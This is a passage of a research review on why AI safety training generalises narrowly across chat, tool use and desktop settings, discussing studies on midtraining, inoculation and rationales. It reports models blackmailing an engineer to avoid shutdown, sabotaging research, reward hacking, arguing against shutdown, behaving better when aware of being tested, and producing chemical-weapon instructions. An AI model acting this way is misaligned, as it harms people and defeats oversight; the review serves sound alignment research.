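*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's investigation of misconduct by its Claude 4 models. In the tests, the model was an *agent*, a system that acts through tools such as email. In one fictional scenario, Claude 4 models learned that they were about to be shut down, and sometimes blackmailed an engineer. Nearly all of their harmlessness training had consisted of conversations without tools. Such training had worked for models used mainly for chat, but the good conduct did not carry over reliably to tool use.

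The researchers considered three explanations for the misconduct. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident, other training might have taught it, or the safety training might have left a gap where the model fell back on habits from pretraining. They favour the third, partly because alignment kept improving during further reinforcement learning. However, that run used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about whether other training taught the misconduct. In training on coding and similar tasks, a model uses tools to do whatever the user asks, which could teach it by contrast to refuse only in chat.

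In a more direct test of the gap, the researchers kept the harmful requests from their chat training but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the request. Mixing these versions into the training made the model improve faster on the agentic tests. The post's introduction calls the reduction in misconduct substantial, while its results section calls the improvement small but significant. Because the researchers changed the tools and system prompts together, the experiment can't show how much the tools contributed.

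The missing tools can't be the whole explanation, because a small set of conversations without tool use, in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas, also improved its conduct as an agent. The older chat data may have lacked the right kind of dilemma as well as the right format.

In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name, although it still misbehaved often under that name. Kutasov and colleagues think that a different name detaches the model from the character that safety training had shaped. If so, the name Claude had become part of a trigger for good conduct.

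### Sonnet 4.5 and training close to the test

Anthropic first tried to fix the problem by training models on artificial scenarios built like the tests, in which the model had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Among its released models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had this training. Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero on blackmail, but in situations very different from the training scenarios it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models.

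The later models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many ways, so this comparison alone can't identify the cause. Experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 are more informative because they all started from the same model. Training on scenarios like the tests reduced misconduct in the tests but not in a broader automated audit, so what the model learned was confined to situations like the tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training also makes misalignment harder to detect, because the tests no longer indicate how the model behaves elsewhere.

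Narrow scenarios and missing reasons could both produce this result. Separating them requires comparisons in which only the reasons change.

### Reward hacking after chat-based safety training

MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar split in a realistic copy of Anthropic's reinforcement learning. Their models had learned *reward hacking*, gaming the test that scores the work instead of doing the task, and had become misaligned more generally. The researchers then gave them safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

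That figure is a share of the earlier rate, so a model that had misbehaved in 40% of cases would still do so in 28% if 70% of its misalignment remained. Much more misalignment remained here than after ordinary chat in the insecure-code experiment, perhaps because agentic tasks resemble chat less than ordinary questions under a coding prompt do.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, and Dubiński and colleagues report that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. The tests left out the training instruction, so this figure measures how far misalignment spread beyond the instruction, not how the models would behave if a user wrote something similar to it.

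How the researchers applied the instruction also mattered. When they rewrote finished episodes as if the instruction had been there all along, then fine-tuned a model on them, misalignment remained, especially on agentic tests. Anthropic has started to use inoculation in training Claude, so the unanswered question about similar instructions also applies to released models.

### A gap on the desktop

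Anthropic says it has applied its improved methods to every released model since Opus 4.5. But in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February 2026, it describes a gap in another setting. In a small pilot, an automated auditor gave the model a simulated desktop with applications such as a word processor and a spreadsheet. Some kinds of misuse appeared that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. In one case the model used a spreadsheet to write detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon, and in another it helped with the accounts of what was strongly implied to be a criminal gang.

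Anthropic concludes that its standard alignment training is "likely less effective" in such settings. Opus 4.5 gave similar results. A separate Anthropic report on sabotage risk repeats the finding, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Better conduct with tools therefore didn't guarantee the same on a desktop, though both involve taking actions. The pilot was small and the system card gives individual cases instead of rates, so the size of the gap is unknown.

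Opus 4.6's refusals also depended partly on how a request was presented, even when the danger was the same. It reliably refused direct requests for help making controlled drugs, but occasionally complied when the same request used chemical notation or looked like an advanced exam question.

Being tested could be another trigger. Opus 4.6 can often distinguish an evaluation from real use, even when its output doesn't mention this. Anthropic's study of the model's internal activity suggests that this awareness modestly reduces misconduct during tests. The company believes a much less aware model would score only slightly worse, but any such effect makes published rates of misconduct somewhat too low.

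### Outside tests of chat and tools

Two studies by researchers outside the companies check whether models that refuse harmful requests in text also refuse to act on them. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave harmful requests to six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with simulated tools for fields such as finance and law. All six sometimes refused in their final message after making a forbidden tool call. Even with a system prompt that stressed safety, this happened in 219 of the harmful runs, or about 5%.

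The scoring may overstate the problem. In four of the six fields, any use of a tool that could reach sensitive data counted as forbidden, so a model that opened a record, saw what it contained and then refused would have failed. The study also didn't test the requests without tools, so it can't show that refusals in chat failed to carry over to tool use. It does show that the system prompt strongly affects behaviour. Across the three prompts tested, the share of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive.

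Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, made the missing comparison for five open models. They wrote matching versions of 384 harmful requests, one for plain chat and others for a model with tools, and used fixed rules to detect unsafe tool calls. The table shows the results with ordinary tool prompts. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if not refused in chat |
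|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (14B) | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62.1% |
| Mistral (7B) | 43.5% | 28.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 76.0% | 22.9% | 47.8% |
| Command R (7B) | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24.1% |

Gupta and colleagues emphasise the third column, which shows that many refusals in chat didn't carry over to tool calls. The last column shows that some did, because every model made unsafe calls less often on requests it had refused in chat. For Llama, the rate was about half. Command R's rates are low partly because it seldom used tools. It made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

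The researchers also located a direction in each model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and is associated with refusing. The signal along this direction was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. But the weaker signal only partly explains the unsafe calls, because restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of them, depending on the model, and mostly by making the model stop using tools.

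The tool prompts named particular tools while the matching chat prompts mentioned none, and some of the gap could come from this wording. The study didn't vary the models' training, so it can't show that chat-heavy safety training caused the gap. It is still independent evidence that, in models from several developers, good conduct can depend on the setting.

### Accidental triggers in ordinary training data

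Unplanned triggers can also be narrower than a setting like "chat". In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers assemble their training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the prompts in a chunk share an accidental feature, the model can tie the behaviour to that feature.

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The error depended on small changes in wording. In 20 attempts at each question, the model always rejected "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never rejected "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Haiku's training data are not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can trace the cause.

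The researchers could trace causes in Tülu 3, an open model, because its training data is published. One part of the data taught it to challenge users' mistakes, and about 250 examples rejected questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The developers wanted it to challenge false premises, but it had partly learned to respond to the form of the question.

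Murray and colleagues retrained models with different numbers of these examples. The unwanted denials became less common when the researchers removed some of the rejections, or when they added questions of the same form about real inventions, with ordinary answers. The added answers didn't explain when to object, and the models still rejected false claims more than 90% of the time. This is some of the best evidence from realistic data that near-miss examples can correct a boundary.

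The researchers built two tools to find such links. The first, SURF, starts with a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a long list of possible prompt features. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five features, the model under test answers them, and a judge scores each answer. SURF then favours the features of the highest-scoring prompts in the next round. SURF needs no access to the tested model's weights or training data.

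The second tool, TURF, traces a failure back to published data. It identifies what was wrong with the response, finds the 1,000 closest matches among the features of the training responses, and counts the features their prompts share. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code when a user asked an ordinary question in very formal language. TURF found elaborate vocabulary in the prompts of 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

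A count like this shows only a correlation, which is why the retraining experiment matters. Of 75 prompts that SURF produced for Haiku, 52% led the model to contradict the user wrongly, but the search targeted failures, so this rate doesn't measure how often they occur in normal use. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made the failures much rarer. This may be because those prompts describe the intended behaviour in detail, but unrelated earlier conversation also reduced Tülu 3's false denials, so the trigger may have included the absence of any text before the question.

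Later training didn't reliably remove the links. Tülu 3 had learned to associate mathematical typesetting codes with a Python tool that it couldn't use, and it generated made-up output for the tool. Even after reinforcement learning on maths, adding the codes to maths questions increased its attempts to use the tool by 50% and lowered its accuracy. Other links grew stronger or weaker during later training, with no clear pattern.

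### A style that spread beyond its prompt

Training for release can also fail to confine a behaviour. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI traced much of this to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. During reinforcement learning, a reward meant to encourage that personality tended to be higher for answers that mentioned these creatures. The reward applied only when the Nerdy system prompt was present.

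ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was concentrated in Nerdy responses, but it also grew outside them during training. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. When OpenAI tracked the habit through training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

Both findings can be true because the Nerdy prompt asks for playful language and would probably have produced more mentions of goblins before any reward. Suppose training doubles the rate from 1% to 2% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.02% without it. The habit is still concentrated in Nerdy responses, but the log-odds have risen by about 0.7 both with and without the prompt. In the two-parameter calculation, training has therefore changed only the general tendency and has not strengthened the link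 to the prompt. A developer who looked only at the final rates would wrongly conclude that training had confined the habit to Nerdy responses.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which it reused some of the models' answers as training examples, so mentions of the creatures could enter data that had no connection with the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5, which was released without the personality, mentioned them more often than its predecessor. OpenAI doesn't report a version trained without the reused answers, so it's unclear how much the loop contributed to the spread. But short fine-tuning experiments can't reveal this route for leakage, because they end before a model's own output becomes training data.

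### When a safety lesson needs to spread

The goblin case fits the concern in Claude's constitution that narrow training has broad effects. In most of the other cases, however, the developer wanted the model to learn a broad lesson and it learned a narrow one. The mechanism that lets a developer confine an exception to one platform can also accidentally confine honesty or refusal behaviour to chat conversations.

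The two-parameter calculation applies equally well to good behaviour, so salience confines a safety lesson to its training setting just as it confines an exception. If a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests using only chat examples, the model refuses less often in other settings when the chat setting is more salient.

The remedy is to include harmful requests in training with tools, on a desktop and under varied system prompts, as well as in chat, so that what the model learns about them is not tied to one setting. Adding only ordinary tasks in those settings is not enough, because they show the model complying and may strengthen the association between tools and obedience.

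A single product can need some learned behaviours to be confined to one setting and others to apply more widely. In the clinicians' case, the model should give the fuller dosing information only on the platform, but it should show a user in danger the same care elsewhere, so the training examples should include that care in both settings.

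## Direct comparisons of training with and without reasons

After finding these gaps in Claude 4's conduct, Anthropic compared several training datasets. Some showed nearly the same situations and the same good conduct but gave more of the assistant's reasons. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on each dataset and tested it in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before this training, it took the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

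The researchers started with about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant in scenarios much like the tests. They used a language model to identify and remove every transcript in which the assistant took the harmful option. Training on the rest reduced the rate of harmful choices only to 15%.

They then generated new responses to such scenarios with an extra system prompt, which they deleted before training. The most effective prompt described an assistant that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to humans. The assistant still declined the harmful option but more often discussed its ethics and values. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

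In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. For example, the user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. These conversations resembled the tests much less, but 3 million tokens of them worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful option taken |
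|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct with more ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers turned off the model's separate reasoning step for all of these datasets, so the "reasons" are explanations in the response itself.

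### Reasons or better responses

Kutasov and colleagues present these results under the heading "the reasons matter more than the actions". The results show that two sets of responses with the same final action can have very different effects, but they are weaker evidence that the reasons caused the difference.

One problem is that the plain demonstrations also contained reasons. In a sample response written without the extra prompt, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because this would compromise its integrity and create unpredictable risks. A sample written with the extra prompt gives more reasons, but it also shows a legitimate way to deal with an unfair performance measure, since the assistant plans to object openly and use proper channels.

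The plain demonstrations may also have given the model little to learn, because they were on-policy responses that Claude wrote without special instructions, and Sonnet 4 already avoided the harmful option in 78% of tests. The extra prompt made the other responses less like what Claude would normally write, which could have strengthened the training whether or not they contained more reasons.

The appendix offers some support for this explanation. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on highly aligned responses lowers misalignment more when the responses follow a system prompt telling the assistant to stop at nothing. This prompt gives no reason to behave well, but it makes good behaviour more surprising, whereas an inoculation prompt makes bad behaviour less surprising.

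The same question about response quality applies to the advice dataset. To produce it, Claude wrote and improved a user's question, then answered it with a system prompt that encouraged responses in line with Claude's constitution. Claude then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without the improvements to the questions, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method. Without the final rewrite, it was 19%, barely better than with no training.

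The answers probably contained ethical reasons before the final rewrite, because the system prompt had already encouraged Claude to follow the constitution. If so, including reasons was not enough. The rewrite could have improved the reasons, the advice or both, and Kutasov and colleagues say only that it made the responses higher quality. Sonnet 4 wrote the data, so the improvement didn't come from imitating a more capable model.

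One of the training conversations shows how hard it is to separate reasons from advice. A cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence may affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains that the decision needs people who know the grid, and suggests ways to make human approval faster. A model could learn to respect human oversight from either the explanation or the suggestions.

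A cleaner test would compare two partial rewrites, one that improves the recommendations without adding or changing reasons, and one that adds reasons without changing the recommendations. If only the second reduced misconduct, there would be much stronger evidence that adding reasons helps.

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories could show a character's motives as well as its actions. But the comparison was with a model trained on neither the documents nor the stories, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked.

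### The same examples after different documents

A better way to isolate the effect of an explanation is to keep the fine-tuning examples fixed and change what the model reads beforehand. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with synthetic documents about a model spec, a text, such as Claude's constitution, in which a developer describes how a model should behave.

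In a simple experiment, researchers wanted to control what a model would infer from a set of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents that explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for things associated with America. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese.

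The first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The result held on average over four training runs. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese examples showed the values less strongly. Because the fine-tuning data was identical, the documents must have caused the difference. This is good evidence that a stated reason can determine which general lesson a model learns from ambiguous examples.

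Li and colleagues also tried the method on misconduct by AI agents. Their documents explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The later examples were simple conversations. In the tests, the model managed a company's email and discovered that it might be replaced. It could then leak company data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced.

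In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated these measurements on the models that Li and colleagues released. The table shows the misalignment rates from both studies.

| Training | Qwen2.5 (32B), original | Qwen2.5, repeated | Qwen3 (32B), original | Qwen3, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 67.4% | 54% | 50.9% |
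| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 47.9% | 14% | 14.0% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 3.3% | 7% | 10.7% |

The documents made much less difference for Qwen3 than for Qwen2.5, and in the repeated measurements they lowered Qwen3's rate by only about three percentage points. Li and colleagues also found that enough examples with written reasoning could match the full method on Qwen3. For this model, the documents mainly reduced the number of examples needed, by about a factor of ten.

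In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers explains that the agent experiments applied the method to models that had already learned to follow instructions, while the cheese experiment applied it to models that had only been pretrained.

### Reasons compared with more detailed rules

The agent experiment compares training with documents to training without them, so it can't show whether the reasons in the documents mattered. Li and colleagues tested this separately with three versions of a spec, all based on the same five rules. One version gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many more detailed subrules. The last two versions were equally long, and they used the same amount of training data for all three.

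Adding reasons and adding subrules both reduced misaligned actions. To see how the two differed, the researchers checked the models' reasoning for "policy misuse", which means reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful action.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with detailed subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

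This is the best-controlled evidence in these studies that reasons add something beyond extra text. It also bears on exceptions, because policy misuse involves applying a rule where it doesn't belong, which a developer would want a clinicians' platform to avoid. But policy misuse is only one category of bad reasoning. The tests also gave the model a chance to do harm but didn't check a range of inputs close to each rule's limits. The improvement from subrules shows that a model can learn to apply rules better without any explanation of their purpose.

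### When a model knows a rule but doesn't follow it

Baines and colleagues tested how easily later examples can override what a model has learned from documents. They invented a shipping office where an AI assigns crews to trading runs. One set of documents described AI dispatchers that follow a charter, which ranks crews by rules that ignore cost. Another set described dispatchers that maximise profit. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches led to the same choice.

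The researchers tested a 110-billion-parameter GLM model on cases where the approaches disagreed, and the documents had a large effect. The version that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the other version chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the opposite approach, the first version followed the charter 13% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

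The model that now usually ignored the charter could still discuss it, and it endorsed following rules over profit about as often as before. A developer who asked the model about its values could therefore have missed the change in its conduct.

Another experiment tested rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. The charter had seven clauses, and the examples showed how to apply five of them. The examples alone, without the documents, taught the model to follow those five reliably. On the other two clauses, the documents raised the GLM model's success rate from 19% to 53%, but a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's only from 26% to 37%. Both gains shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of these two clauses in the documents with general descriptions.

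These results show that a model can remember an account of how it should behave and still follow a small number of contrary examples. They don't count directly against rationales, because the charter documents mostly described a procedure and a goal and gave little justification for following either. Baines and colleagues also ran most conditions only once.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reports limits, in experiments with documents about aligned and misaligned AI systems. Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse on closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the choice of documents made no substantial difference. The documents were not explanations of particular rules, so the findings mainly show that training documents may not affect a model's later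 behaviour.

### Spreading too little and spreading too much

The studies by Kutasov's and Li's teams mostly measure how far a wanted behaviour spreads. If a model trained on advice about users' dilemmas learns to avoid blackmail, it has applied the lesson well beyond its training data. That much spread is desirable for a general value such as honesty, but not for an exception that should apply only on one platform.

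The Anthropic researchers found that demonstrations alone changed conduct too little, while the concern in Claude's constitution is that narrow training will change a model's general character too much, and both can be true. A demonstration is likely to have little general effect if the model already behaves that way in most situations, or if it can connect the lesson to an obvious feature of the training scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 behaved much worse in situations far from its training scenarios, which is consistent with this. The effects of training are more likely to spread when the examples differ greatly from the model's usual behaviour, suggest a familiar character trait and have no clear marker or contrast examples.

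Insecure code meets most of the conditions for the effects of training to spread widely. Sonnet 4's transcripts of good conduct met few of them, because the model usually behaved well already. People may also judge the same amount of spread differently depending on what they hoped for. Researchers were alarmed when GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, gave misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary questions, but a developer who wanted to teach a model a general value would be disappointed if it improved on only 20% of its failures.

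A reason could solve either problem, depending on how far it extends. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) report an experiment in which a statement made a behaviour much broader. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, then asked it questions unrelated to maths, such as what gift to buy. In one version, every training response began by stating that the model always puts its final answer in a box.

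| Sentence before each training response | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |

De la Fuente and Conmy wanted the model to box every answer, so they count the increase as better generalisation. Had they wanted boxes only in maths, the examples alone would have confined the behaviour fairly well, with at most about 10 percentage points of leakage, and adding the statement would have spread it to other questions. However, the statement describes a policy without justifying it, and its "always" covers every kind of question. A statement about maths alone, perhaps explaining that software needs to find the answer, might have kept the model from boxing answers elsewhere.

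The effect of the neutral sentence is harder to understand. Other neutral sentences produced rates between 21.5% and 62.5%, and the researchers have no explanation. The model may have learned to begin all its responses with the neutral sentence and then box whatever answer followed, which would make the sentence a trigger that the model itself produces. Researchers could check this by counting boxed answers separately in responses with and without the sentence.

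If this is right, the position of a rationale matters as well as its content. The developer can remove a sentence added to the training prompts at test time, as happened with the irrelevant sentences that sometimes suppressed behaviour, but if the sentence is in the training responses, the model can reproduce it in new situations, along with the behaviour.

The same study also tested a richer behaviour, concern for animal welfare. Training on responses that gave animal-related reasons produced more concern on new prompts than training on responses that gave the same practical advice for ordinary practical reasons. The model trained on animal-related reasons still answered coding and science questions normally, so a value taught with reasons can spread to relevant situations without appearing everywhere. But the comparison set also contained reasons, and the models differed clearly in their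 average level of concern but not in how much they leaked.

Explanations can also strengthen bad lessons. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to argue against being shut down, training on the responses that most fully explained why its continued operation mattered produced the strongest self-preserving behaviour in new scenarios.

### A stated purpose for insecure code

Dubiński and colleagues ran the closest tests of whether reasons confine a behaviour. One test uses the same insecure code as the original work on emergent misalignment, but in the training prompts the user openly asks for insecure code and gives a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure programming. The wording and purpose vary across prompts.

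The original researchers had found no broad misalignment after this training, and their explanation was that a stated purpose makes the insecure code understandable without assuming a malicious author. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight usual questions.

They then put each question inside a message about preparing class materials. The message said that the answer would contain no intentional errors and that the purpose was legitimate, so it didn't ask for anything harmful.

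| Model trained on insecure code for teaching | Misaligned answers with the classroom message |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3% |

The GPT-4.1 figure is an average over seven trained copies, and the rates were much higher on some questions. Copies trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same message, so the classroom wording alone can't explain the result. The stated purpose seems to have kept misalignment out of ordinary conversations but made classroom language a trigger for it. GPT-4o showed no clear effect of this kind, even when the researchers put the questions inside a code template, and it is unclear why the two models differed.

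Training on the same insecure code led to far less misalignment on ordinary prompts when the training prompts both requested insecure code and gave a purpose for it. This seems to favour giving reasons, but the request may also have contributed, because writing insecure code for someone who asks for it is different from secretly giving it to someone who wants working code. A third set of prompts that requested insecure code without giving a purpose would show how much the purpose contributed. The inoculation experiments suggest that a request or a description could be enough, because a prompt announcing a subtle error in the code reduced misalignment without justifying the error.

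### Written reasoning in the training responses

In another version of their experiment with wrong trivia answers, Dubiński and colleagues also varied the explanation inside the responses. Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning before each answer, often explaining that the user wanted an incorrect reply. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 either on the reasoning and the answers or on the answers alone. They then asked it the usual questions with the original instruction in place and its own reasoning turned off.

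| Training responses from Qwen | DeepSeek's misaligned answers with the training instruction |
|---|---|
| Answers from the earlier experiment, written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| Answers written after reasoning, with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| Answers written after reasoning, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

The drop from 6.3% to 3.1% is the best estimate of what the written reasons added, because the answers were the same with and without them. That would be a meaningful benefit if it holds up, but the researchers trained only three copies of the model on each dataset. The effect also appeared in Qwen3-32B, but was weaker.

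Most of the improvement over the earlier experiment occurred without reasoning in the training data. The answers without reasoning still contained the empty tags that normally surround it, which Dubiński and colleagues suggest may have had some effect. Qwen may also have written different answers after thinking about them. Comparing 18.4% directly with 3.1% would therefore exaggerate how much the explanations helped.

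These rates measure breadth, because the trigger instruction was present throughout. With other system prompts, including one that asked for correct answers, both new versions of DeepSeek behaved almost like the original model. Leakage was already so low that reasons could reduce it only slightly. All the models also trained with an instruction that presented the wrong answers as a game, so even the training without written reasoning included a crude rationale.

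### A test of reasons and leakage

No known experiment teaches the same exception with and without a reason and measures leakage in both cases. The clinicians' platform from the earlier example would make a good test.

All the models would receive identical fine-tuning examples, and the rationale would appear only in documents they read beforehand, as in Li and colleagues' cheese experiment. This would avoid the main problem with the advice dataset, because the quality of the responses could not differ between groups. The documents would come in four versions:

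| Documents | Content |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant | The platform's history, staff and offices |
| Rule only | When to give full dosing information, with detailed cases |
| Rule with a narrow reason | The same rule, because verified clinicians have the training to use the figures safely |
| Rule with a broad reason | The same rule, because people make better decisions when they have full information |

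The documents should be equally long and well written, and should mention the platform equally often. Equal mentions matter because even O'Brien and colleagues' documents about baking reduced leakage. A group trained without these documents would show whether extra text about the platform has its own effect.

Comparing the rule alone with the narrow reason would show whether an explanation adds anything to a clear description of the boundary. The broad reason is a useful check because it applies equally well to patients. If models learn from the content of reasons, the broad reason should cause more leakage than the narrow one, even with the same rule and examples. If both reasons had the same effect, we would have grounds to doubt that the models were using what the reasons meant.

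The researchers should run the experiment with different numbers of contrast examples. With many, every group might have almost no leakage, as Saxena's medical models did, and the experiment could not detect any benefit from the reasons.

The tests should include the near misses and the unfamiliar descriptions of clinicians' platforms suggested earlier. If a reason reduced leakage by making the model withhold information from clinicians, that would not support the constitution's claim about better generalisation. To measure how broadly the training generalised, the tests should also include conversations about other subjects on the platform and questions designed to detect bluntness or self-protection.

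A fair comparison also needs the behaviour to be equally strong in every group. Suppose training on bare examples raises the rate of full dosing information from 0.7% to 95% on the platform and 6% elsewhere. If adding a rationale did nothing but weaken the behaviour, to 80% on the platform, the rate elsewhere would fall to about 4% in the two-parameter calculation, even though the model had not learned a better boundary. Researchers could avoid mistaking a weaker behaviour for a better boundary by adjusting the length of training until the groups had similar rates on the platform.

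The differences may be small, so detecting them could take many answers and training runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in leakage from 4 to 2 percentage points, when the untrained rate is close to zero, a study would need about 1,100 independent answers per group. Answers from the same trained copy are not independent, and the Hitler experiments showed how much copies can differ when only the random seed changes. Ten copies per group, each answering several hundred questions, would be a reasonable start.

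Finally, the researchers should train every copy further on ordinary data that includes a few examples contradicting the rule, then repeat the tests. Baines and colleagues' results suggest that even 2% could change a model's behaviour without changing its explanation of the rule.
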